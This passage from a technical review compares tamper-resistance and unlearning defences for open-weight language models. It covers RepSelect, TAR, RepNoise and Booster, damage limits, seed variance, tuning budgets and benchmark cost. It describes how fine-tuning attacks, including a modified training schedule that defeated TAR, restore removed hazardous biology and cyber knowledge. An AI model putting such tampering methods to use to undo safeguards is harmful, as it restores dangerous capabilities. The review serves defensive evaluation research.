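where $v_i$ is a direction, $\lambda_i$ is its strength and $\lambda_{\min}$ is the strength of the weakest of the 512. A direction 20 times as strong as the weakest keeps a twentieth of its size. RepSelect does the same for the outputs of each weight matrix, so the gradient along that direction shrinks to a four-hundredth. Directions outside the 512 stay as they were.

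The method mixes families, since its forget loss is reversed training, a specialised objective, and its adapter simulates one round of fine-tuning, as meta-learning does. Removing the adapter made little difference on WMDP but reduced the benefit by between 14% and 66% on three other datasets.

Sondej and colleagues' results are more convincing than their explanation that the weaker directions are specific to the forget set. In Llama, the ten strongest directions account for 4.3 times as large a share of the variation on forget-set text as on retain-set text, while the ratio for the weakest group they measured is only 1.4. By that measure, the strong directions are more specific to the forget set. The figures do support another explanation, that ordinary text makes little use of each weak direction, so changes there do little harm. This fits the researchers' current recommendation, based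 on later tests, to use the retain set instead of the forget set to find the directions to avoid.

### How the comparison worked

Every method had the same damage limit. Sondej and colleagues measured how far the edited model's predictions had moved from the original's on 128 Wikipedia passages, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_s \sum_v p_{\theta_0}(v \mid s)\, \log \frac{p_{\theta_0}(v \mid s)}{p_{\theta}(v \mid s)}$$

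Here $s$ is the text so far and $v$ runs over all possible next tokens. The limit was 0.01. If the original model gives two words a 50% probability each, an edit that shifts them to 57% and 43% produces a divergence of about 0.01.

The researchers ran each method until it reached the limit, then attacked the last version within the limit by fine-tuning it for ten passes on related material that did not include the test questions. They recorded the highest probability that the model gave to the correct or harmful answers at any point. They tuned every method over 30 trials, each including the attack, and chose the settings that gave the lowest score after the attack. A method tuned only on its results before the attack might have done worse.

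The comparison covered three models and five datasets. One of the models sends different tokens through different parts of its network. Three datasets covered knowledge of hazardous biology, cybersecurity and real people, and the other two covered the tendencies to give advice on animal abuse and to flatter the user. The models acquired all of this in their original training, so the comparison avoids the problem with invented facts inserted by fine-tuning.

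In all 15 combinations, RepSelect lowered the post-attack answer probability by 4 to 40 times as much as the best of five other methods, with a median of 10. On biology questions with Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, the original model gave the right answers an average probability per token of 16.8% after the attack. The average was 2 points lower with NPO (14.8%) and 13 points lower with RepSelect (3.8%). When the models wrote their own answers, word overlap with the correct answer after the attack was also lowest for RepSelect, at 16.9%, compared with 25.2% for the best competitor and 28.3% for the original model.

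These results are strong, but the multiples need careful reading because they divide by the competitors' drops, which were often tiny. In the biology example, NPO had reduced the probability only from 16.0% to 13.7% before any attack. Most of RepSelect's lead there comes from removing more knowledge within the limit, and only a small part of either model's score comes from relearning.

The animal-abuse data give clearer evidence about resistance, since some competing methods matched RepSelect before the attack but lost nearly all of their effect afterwards. RepSelect kept a modest effect, reducing the probability of each token by about 13%. Sondej and colleagues point out that this compounds over a 50-token answer, leaving about 0.1% of the original probability. That figure applies to one exact wording, but an attacker would accept any of the many ways to phrase a harmful answer.

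RepSelect was also tested against attackers who know how it works. One applied the same shrinking to its own updates, and another trained only along the weaker directions. Both recovered less than ordinary fine-tuning. Storing the weights at lower precision and fine-tuning on harmless text recovered almost nothing. However, the defender had 30 attempts against a known attack, and the attacker did not get a similar search against the finished defence. *TamperBench*'s main comparison did the reverse, with 40 configurations per attack and each defence at its default settings, so neither shows what happens when both sides tune.

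The comparison properly covers two families, specialised objectives and activation noising. The first is represented by gradient difference, NPO, SimNPO and UNDIAL, which trains a model on an adjusted copy of its own predictions, and the second by RMU. Adversarial training appears only in a side test on one model, where NPO with SAM reached 15.6% after the attack, slightly worse than plain NPO. Fan and colleagues had found that SAM helped, but Sondej and colleagues reused NPO's settings without tuning the combination. They discuss meta-learning but don't test TAR or any other method from that family, and they leave out pruning, rerouting, RepNoise and ELM.

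### Is one damage limit fair?

Divergence on Wikipedia text measures only one kind of damage. Sondej and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B by varying the divergence limit from 0.003 to 0.3. At 0.3, RepSelect's MMLU score had fallen from 0.713 to 0.494, while the other methods still scored at least 0.68 under the same limit.

RepSelect does best here regardless of the choice of measure. At the strictest limit, 0.003, its post-attack probability was 7.7%, and none of the other methods got below 11% even at the loosest limit. When the gap is smaller, the choice of measure could easily change which method does best.

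It could also favour some families over others, because they break models in different ways. Gradient difference ruins conversation long before multiple-choice scores. RMU scrambles hidden states on text that resembles the forget set, so its side effects may fall on ordinary biology, which a random Wikipedia passage rarely covers. Training against attacks on refusal can make a model refuse harmless requests, as the LAT model that Brugere and colleagues tested always did, and predictions on encyclopedia text would not reveal that. Pruning deletes neurons in batches, so it may overshoot a tight limit where gradual training could stop just below it. A model trained with RMU can also lose an ability within a few steps, as in the Perl runs, so it is hard to stop at a chosen level.

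Separate limits for each family would be worse, though. People who use the model suffer the same loss whichever method caused it, and a lenient limit for meta-learning would hide its main weakness. It would be better to give every family the same set of limits, covering conversation, general knowledge, subjects close to the target and the refusal of harmless requests. But each extra limit is another chance for a good method to fail narrowly, as RMU does when the MMLU limit moves by one point.

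A strict limit on damage can also remove an entire family from the comparison. The full version of TAR would fail a limit of 5 points lost on general knowledge. The version with only the meta-learning loop would just pass, and it kept much of the resistance in Tamirisa and colleagues' tests. A matched-damage benchmark should arguably include that version, because choosing the one with the best headline resistance and then disqualifying it would reveal little about meta-learning.

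### Trade-off curves

Most of these difficulties come from combining damage and the post-attack score into one number. A benchmark could instead publish a curve for each method, plotting the post-attack score against the damage measured before the attack. If one method's curve is below another's everywhere, that method is better for any developer who accepts those measures. If the curves cross, the choice depends on how much damage the developer can tolerate, which a single ranking would hide.

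Even the single points in Che's table can narrow a developer's choice. Every method except PB&J, RMU and TAR has an alternative that does at least as well on both weighted utility loss and the worst tampering result. RMU with LAT ties with PB&J under attack but loses more utility, and rerouting, which has the best unlearning score, is narrowly worse than PB&J on both measures. Subject to the caveats about rounding and how Che and colleagues chose the versions, a developer could ignore the other five methods but would still have to choose among PB&J, RMU and TAR.

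Curves need more runs because each point requires its own defended model and attack. The eight saved versions of each method in Che's collection would already give a rough curve, and testers can rescale RepSelect's single weight change to many strengths without retraining. Testers should tune the settings separately at each level of damage. Sondej and colleagues reused the best settings for a limit of 0.01 when they varied their limit, so the other methods may look worse at the looser limits than they would with separate tuning.

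The attacker's budget adds a third quantity, since a method can lead after 50 steps and trail after 5,000. Publishing one set of curves for each of two or three budgets would keep the results readable. A developer or regulator who needs a yes-or-no answer can still get one from the curves, provided they choose a damage limit and a budget before seeing which method wins.

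## Tuning, random variation and the cost of a full comparison

Two testers can run the same attack on the same defended model and reach opposite verdicts, even if the damage limit and attack budget are fixed in advance. One reason is that fine-tuning is partly random. A random seed determines, for example, the order in which the model processes the attacker's examples. Fine-tuning also involves many small choices that papers seldom report in full. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) showed how much these details can change a result in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*.

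### Two defences tested again

Qi and colleagues retested RepNoise and TAR, whose designers had clearly stated which attacks the defences should survive. They used the designers' released models, tested mostly attacks covered by the original claims, and checked their evaluation methods with both teams.

The original RepNoise test gave the same result every time because its code processed the harmful examples in a fixed order and always picked the model's most likely next token. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. At two of the three attack strengths, the most successful run left the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended one. The published scores fell within the range of the five runs, so the original team had reported its result correctly, but its test captured only one of a wide range of possible results.

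The results for TAR were similar. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two attacks failed completely and that a third restored the WMDP biology score only to about 45%. When Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times with the original code, the best run of each brought the score above 60%, close to that of the undefended model.

A single run can easily miss a weakness of this kind. If an attack succeeds with probability $p$ each time, the chance of at least one success in $n$ runs is

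$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

An attack that works 30% of the time will usually fail in a single test, but an attacker who tries it five times has an 83% chance of success. The attack's highest score across runs therefore matters more than its average. A benchmark that reports the highest score has to give every defence the same number of runs, because that score tends to rise with more runs.

Qi and colleagues next replaced the two teams' own training programs with a widely used library, keeping the data and main settings the same. The attacks became more successful and more consistent. The programs differed in details that few readers of a paper would think to check, such as which tokens counted towards the training loss.

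A slight change to the training schedule also made the attack on TAR succeed reliably. Qi and colleagues found this change by examining why some earlier attacks had failed. In those attacks, the attacker's error rose sharply during the first few steps because the gradients were very large, and the resulting weight changes probably ruined the model. An attack that avoided this jump recovered most of the lost score, so TAR's protection may have come largely from instability in the attacker's training.

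Scores also depended on how the questions were formatted and how the answers were read. The first released version of TAR scored about 25% on WMDP biology in the standard format, which is the score expected from guessing. With the same weights, it scored above 45% when Qi and colleagues put the questions into Llama 3's usual chat format and had people or GPT-4o read the answers from its responses.

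TAR's designers then released a second version, because the first version's retain set had accidentally included biology text. The new version no longer gained from the chat format, but it often produced nonsense when Qi and colleagues asked it 100 harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" They measured this by the answers' perplexity under another model, GPT-2, which is high when GPT-2 predicts the text poorly. The average perplexity was 3.8 for the undefended model, 5.0 for the first version of TAR and 16.4 for the second.

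Both versions had other side effects that the original evaluation had missed:

| Test | No defence | TAR, first version | TAR, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7% | 55.7% | 55.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.4% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7% | 4.0% | 21.1% |
| Harmful requests fulfilled (SORRY-Bench) | 22.2% | 58.3% | 32.2% |

A developer who looked only at MMLU would see a loss of about 10 points and might accept it, unaware that the model could hardly do school mathematics any more. The last row shows that removing biology knowledge also made the model more willing to help with other harmful requests, perhaps because the additional training weakened its refusals.

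Qi and colleagues also object to averaging over attacks. Tamirisa and colleagues reported TAR's mean score over 28 attacks, but 20 were the same kind of fine-tuning on the same dataset with different settings. Only two used LoRA, and both broke the defence. If 26 attacks leave a score of 29% and two raise it to 65%, the average is still below 32%. Adding variants of a failed attack would lower the average further without making the model safer.

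Later work supports most of this. *TamperBench* found similarly severe damage in a released TAR model, and its search program lets the attacker choose the prompt format. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* confirms that the seed affects RepNoise's results. In the paper's main experiment, models gave harmful answers to 15.7% of questions with RepNoise and 27.5% with BECON, the paper's own defence, after a medium-strength attack. With two further seeds, the RepNoise figures were 44.4% and 36.9%, which reversed the order of the two defences.

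### How large the random variation is

Undefended models also show this variation. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two ordinary open-weight models on harmless instructions, five times each with different seeds, and then gave them 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, a Llama model with one billion parameters fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another, after otherwise identical training.

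Some of that gap comes from the test itself. The models' answers were partly random, so even repeated tests of a single fine-tuned model gave different scores. If this randomness were the only source of variation, five scores near 78% on 440 requests would typically span no more than about five points, so the fine-tuned models probably also differed in how harmful they were.

Differences between defences are often no larger. In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026) combined Booster with Vaccine, which trains a model to stay safe when something disturbs its hidden states. They trained and attacked the combination, VaccineBooster, twice with the same settings. Their resilience score combines refusals with a count of harm-related words.

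| Model | Refusals after attack | Resilience score |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine alone | 30% | 69.5 |
| VaccineBooster, first run | 20% | 72.0 |
| VaccineBooster, second run | 40% | 81.0 |
| Booster alone | 50% | 82.0 |

The two runs of VaccineBooster differ by 9 points, while the largest gap between methods is 12.5. On the first run the combination looks barely better than Vaccine alone, and on the second it nearly matches Booster. Akram and colleagues point this out and decline to rank the methods by this score.

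They used only ten prompts, so one changed answer moves the refusal rate by ten points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs roughly

$$n \approx 7.84\;\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

prompts for each model. That is 36 prompts to tell 50% from 20%, and 384 to tell 50% from 40%. Some differences in published comparisons are far smaller. In Che's table, PB&J scored 64% after the worst tampering attack and rerouting scored 66%. Separating those two would take about 8,900 questions, seven times as many as WMDP has on biology. Testing both models on the same questions reduces the number somewhat, because the comparison can then focus on the questions that only one of them answers correctly.

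Adding test questions doesn't reduce variation that comes from training. RepNoise's three scores have a standard deviation of about 15 points, and the limited number of test questions (699) would account for a standard deviation of less than two points. If two defences both varied this much, detecting a 5-point difference between their averages would take about 140 runs of each. With three runs each, only a gap of more than 30 points could be detected reliably. RepNoise may be unusually erratic, and three scores are a weak basis for estimating its spread, but the example suggests that many small gaps in the earlier tables are not evidence of real differences.

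Scores also depend on the grader. In *TamperBench*, undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.85 across the malicious attacks when GPT-4o-mini scored its answers, and 0.76 when a smaller fine-tuned grader did. This gap is harmless if one grader scores every defence, but it is larger than most of the differences between defences in that study.

A benchmark should treat randomness in the defence differently from randomness in the attack. Let $\theta_{m,s}$ be the model that results from training with method $m$ and seed $s$, and $a_r$ an attack with seed $r$. A suitable score for the method is

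$$\bar{H}(m) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\; \max_{a,\,r}\; M\big(a_r(\theta_{m,s})\big)$$

where $M$ is again the score on the removed ability and $S$ is the number of defence seeds. The formula takes the maximum over attacks because the attacker keeps the best result, and the average over defence seeds because the ranking is supposed to describe the method, not one lucky model. Qi and colleagues varied only the attack, since they had a single released model of each kind. Akram and colleagues repeated both stages, but only for one configuration.

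### Claimed and independently measured resistance

Casper and colleagues compare designers' claims that their defences resist thousands of harmful examples or more with the results of outside tests, in which defences lasted several hundred steps at best. Defences that lasted longer usually greatly reduced the model's knowledge and fluency.

The difference in units can't explain the whole gap. TAR's designers claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps, but Qi and colleagues broke it with attacks of 1,000 steps, in several cases using the same settings. A designer who runs each attack once has a fair chance of missing the run that succeeds.

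Designers also keep adjusting a defence until it survives the attacks they have, and outsiders then test it with different ones. Even a team acting in good faith will tend to stop too early if it stops when its own tests look good.

Overlapping data may contribute as well. BECON's designers, like Qi and colleagues before them, found that the harmful questions in commonly used training, attack and evaluation sets overlap, so they built three separate sets for their own experiments. The effect on a defence's score is hard to predict, because a defence may do well on questions it has already seen, but an attack that trains on the test questions will look more effective than it is.

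Outside testers also have an incentive, since breaking a published defence makes a better paper than failing to break it. But a successful attack still shows that the defence fails at that budget, whatever the tester's motive, whereas a failed attack leaves open whether a better one exists. When outside tests disagree with the developers' own, the lower resistance figure is therefore normally more credible.

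The figure of several hundred steps is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, however. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed the attacks used in earlier papers and concluded that they are hard to compare because the models, training data, text length and amount of text per step all vary. Their own result, up to 10,000 steps for filtered pretraining data, comes from tests on models they built themselves.

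Some designers now report when their defences stop working. A model defended with BECON gave harmful answers to 1% of questions after five passes through the attacker's data, 27% after twenty, 50% after fifty and 52.5% after a hundred. The last figure is little better than RepNoise's 55.8% and TAR's 54.9%. Results at several stages of an attack are more useful than a single claim of resistance, though BECON's designers used only one random seed to save computation.

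### Which version of a defence to test

A tester including TAR or Booster can download a model defended by the method's designers or train a new one. Testing the downloaded model is the fairest way to assess what the designers achieved, and a failure can't be blamed on a faulty reimplementation. But the tester can't then choose the starting model, the amount of damage or the training seed. The downloaded model also goes out of date, as the two versions of TAR show.

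Training a new model with the designers' settings removes these restrictions, but those settings aren't always clear. When Hossain and colleagues re-implemented seven defences for *TamperBench*, they had to change the published settings for some. CTRL's 50 passes through the training data made the model forget too much, so they used five. SDD had little effect at its published learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step, so they raised the rate fortyfold. RSN-Tune gave no measurable protection in their version or in the designers' own code.

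Implementations that share a name can also be different methods. *TamperBench* includes a second implementation of TAR, copied from the T-Vaccine code, in which the simulated attacker takes one step instead of 64. This version is closer to Booster than to the original TAR, and it belongs with adversarial training, not meta-learning. Reporting its results as "TAR" would mislead readers who are comparing the families.

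Research teams may tune competing methods less carefully than their own. In the BECON experiments, TAR let through 43% of harmful questions after five passes, far more than RepNoise (13%), Booster (1.4%) or Vaccine (1.6%). Elsewhere, TAR usually resists tampering better than its rivals. TAR may work poorly on Llama 2, or its settings may have been wrong, but the published results don't show which.

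### What tuning changed

Hossain and colleagues directly tested the effect of tuning in a three-stage experiment, using Booster and the one-step version of TAR on three starting models. Because several defences had been designed for weaker attackers, the team prepared a weakened fine-tuning attack, limited to 64 steps and with only 2% harmful data.

1. For each starting model, search 40 configurations of the weakened attack on the undefended model and keep the most effective.
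2. Try 30 configurations of the defence against that one attack and keep the configuration with the lowest post-attack score.
3. Search again for the best weakened attack and the best full-strength attack on the resulting model.

Under the weakened attack, tuning cut Booster's StrongREJECT score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. The reductions were smaller elsewhere, from 0.56 to 0.41 for Booster on the Llama-3-8B base model and from 0.39 to 0.22 for the one-step TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Tuning also reduced the damage to MMLU-Pro scores in five of six cases. Under the full-strength attack, every version of both defences, tuned or not, had a StrongREJECT score of at least 0.82.

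Against a weak attacker, Booster would look mediocre on Qwen3-8B with its default settings and excellent after tuning. A comparison that uses default settings partly measures how well those settings suit the chosen model. Against a strong attacker, both versions failed, so tuning made no practical difference.

Hossain and colleagues tuned the defences only against the weakened attack, and the protection did not carry over to the stronger one. Tuning against the strong attack might have worked better, so the experiment doesn't show that tuning is useless against it. However, every defence in the wider study failed, which gives little reason to expect much improvement.

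### Who should tune, and against which attack

A method's designers know best how to tune it, but they also want it to win. Benchmark organisers are more neutral but less skilled with any particular method. A reasonable compromise is to let the designers submit a tuned model for each starting model, with a record of what they tried, and have other people attack it. Where the designers don't take part, the organisers could tune the method themselves and include the published settings among their trials, so that no method does worse merely because the search missed those settings.

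The size of the tuning budget is harder to set, because some methods need far more computation per trial than others. Thirty trials of TAR on each of three models would take 90 training runs, or 4.3 million simulated attack steps at about 48,000 per run. Thirty trials of NPO take about as much computation as 30 ordinary fine-tuning runs. Giving each method the same amount of computation has the opposite bias and might leave TAR with a single trial while NPO gets hundreds. Equal trials suit a developer who can afford any method that works, while equal computation suits a small laboratory. I expect the two rules to produce different rankings often enough that a benchmark should publish the computation used for tuning next to each score.

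The attack used for tuning matters as much as the budget. Sondej and colleagues tuned every method against the same attack they later used to compare them. This treats the methods equally but rewards settings that suit that one attack. A benchmark could instead release some attacks for tuning and hold back others for the final test, as machine-learning competitions do with data.

Choosing the best of many configurations also exaggerates a defence's strength. If 30 configurations are equally good and the post-attack score varies randomly with a standard deviation of 5 points, the one with the lowest score will appear about 10 points better than it is. The attack on it may just have been unlucky, and a real attacker would try again. The tester therefore has to attack the chosen model again, as Hossain and colleagues did in their third stage. This correction is less important for the attacker's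 40 trials, because a lucky attack produces a harmful model that the attacker can keep.

### The size of a full comparison

A comparison that covered all five families properly might include 12 methods, so that most families have at least two. Three starting models would show whether the results depend on the model. With *TamperBench*'s nine attacks and 40 trials per attack, and three training seeds for each defence, the number of attack runs is

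$$12 \times 3 \times 9 \times 40 \times 3 = 38{,}880$$

That is about six times the 6,720 fine-tuning runs used for *TamperBench*'s main results (21 models, eight attacks and 40 trials). If each run and its tests took an hour on one data-centre processor, and each hour cost three dollars, the total would be about 117,000 dollars. With 64 processors, the work would take 25 days. An academic group would struggle to pay for this, but a large AI company could easily afford it.

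Individual attacks vary widely around this average. Hossain and colleagues estimate that their ninth attack, which perturbs the model's internal representations, takes seven to eight times as much computation as a fine-tuning attack. Running it 40 times per model would add almost as much computation as the other eight attacks together. They instead ran it with one fixed configuration, which gave it less chance to succeed than the attacks with 40 trials.

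None of this includes tuning the defences. Thirty tuning trials for each of the 36 pairs of method and starting model would add 1,080 training runs. Checking each resulting model against one fixed attack would add only 1,080 attack runs, but running the full search over nine attacks on each would add 388,800, ten times the size of the main comparison. Trade-off curves would multiply the work again, because each level of damage needs its own tuned models.

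### Making it smaller

The easiest way to reduce the number of runs is to drop weak methods early. A first stage could test all 12 methods on one starting model with two attacks, ten trials and one seed, which takes 240 runs. A second stage would test the best six on two models with four attacks, 20 trials and two seeds, which adds 1,920 runs. Only the best three would then get the full test, which takes 9,720 runs. The total is 11,880 runs, less than a third of the original number.

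This works well if a method is dropped because an attack has pushed it past a fixed threshold, since more testing could not reverse that failure. Dropping methods by rank is riskier. If scores vary with a standard deviation of 15 points, a single run of each of two defences will put the worse one ahead about a third of the time, even when their true scores are 10 points apart. A meta-learning method that trained badly once could be eliminated in the first stage, leaving no method from its family in the comparison. The organisers could prevent this by keeping at least one method from each family until the last stage, but that would require more runs.

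Searching for the best attack settings only on the undefended models saves more runs. The search takes 1,080 runs, and trying the five best settings for each attack on all 108 defended models takes another 4,860, for a total of 5,940. But such a search cannot detect the weaknesses of a particular defence. The schedule that defeated TAR was a response to a problem in training TAR, so there is no reason to expect that a search on an ordinary Llama model would have favoured it.

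Sharing defended models would divide the computing work among many teams. If everyone used the same attacks and starting models, a team with a new method would need only 3,240 attack runs to add it to the existing results. Che and colleagues have already published defended models, but only for one starting model and with a single training run per method. Shared models would also retain any flaws in how they were made, such as the biology text in TAR's first retain set. Teams would have to share the defended models and scores but withhold the successfully attacked versions.

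Smaller models need less compute per run and may be adequate for testing attacks. Hossain and colleagues ran 30-trial searches on two larger undefended models. After harmful fine-tuning with LoRA, Qwen3-32B reached a StrongREJECT score of 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for their eight-billion-parameter versions. The larger models were no harder to tamper with. The experiment included no defended models, so it does not show whether a defence that works at eight billion parameters also works at 70 billion.

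Shortening the tests also makes their scores less precise. *TamperBench* uses 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, which gives a standard error of about 1.6 points for the TAR model, which scores 18% before any attack. The rules exclude any attack that lowers that model's score by more than 1.8 points. Using the same questions before and after the attack reduces the error in the measured change, but chance could still decide which attacks count.

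| Change | Attack runs | Main loss |
|---|---|---|
| Full comparison | 38,880 | None |
| One starting model | 12,960 | Results may not hold for other models |
| Staged elimination | 11,880 | A good method may drop out by chance |
| Attack settings from undefended models | 5,940 | Weaknesses of particular defences go unnoticed |
| Adding one method to shared results | 3,240 | Every team depends on the same models and rules |

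Harmless stand-ins such as Perl make the work easier to share, though they don't reduce the number of runs. Anyone could publish the training data, the attacks and even the restored models, and a program could check the answers. Proud and Fram also trained models to refuse geography questions, so stand-ins can test refusal as well as lost knowledge. It is still unclear whether the methods would rank the same way on dangerous material. Running a few methods from different families on both kinds of target would give some evidence and take much less work than doing the whole comparison on hazardous data.

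### Obstacles that computing cannot remove

Even published methods can be hard to test when their code is missing or incomplete. Qi and colleagues had the original code for both defences, yet got different results when they used an ordinary training library. A tester who has only a paper must guess many such details. If the re-implemented defence then fails, nobody can be sure whether the method is weak or the re-implementation is wrong. Hossain and colleagues reduced this risk by testing each of their seven re-implementations before using it. They tried to reproduce published results for two of them, SDD and T-Vaccine, and neither matched exactly. With T-Vaccine, they measured harmful answers to 7% of requests, compared with 15% in the original paper.

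Publishing hazardous test data, such as detailed questions and training texts about pathogens, would help attackers, but keeping it private would prevent other researchers from checking the results. A government institute or another trusted organisation could hold the data and test submitted models, but it would then decide whose models get tested and how often.

A fixed public benchmark also encourages designers to fit their methods to it. Casper and colleagues warn that weak tampering tests may encourage developers to pass them with superficial safeguards. TAR's unstable training is an example of what such a safeguard could look like. It stopped several standard attacks, but a small change to the schedule got around it. Research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a classifier, has had a similar problem. Qi and colleagues note that after a decade of this work,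 leading conferences still publish defences that small adaptations of known attacks can defeat.

If the organisers kept the attacks private and replaced them regularly, it would be harder to fit a defence to them, but scores from different years would no longer be comparable. Qi and colleagues suggest making a more modest claim, modelled on the certification of safes. A safe with a TL-15 rating has withstood an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A similar rating could list the classes of attack, the number of attempts and the amount of computing that a defence had withstood, and a developer could then judge whether a likely attacker would exceed those limits.
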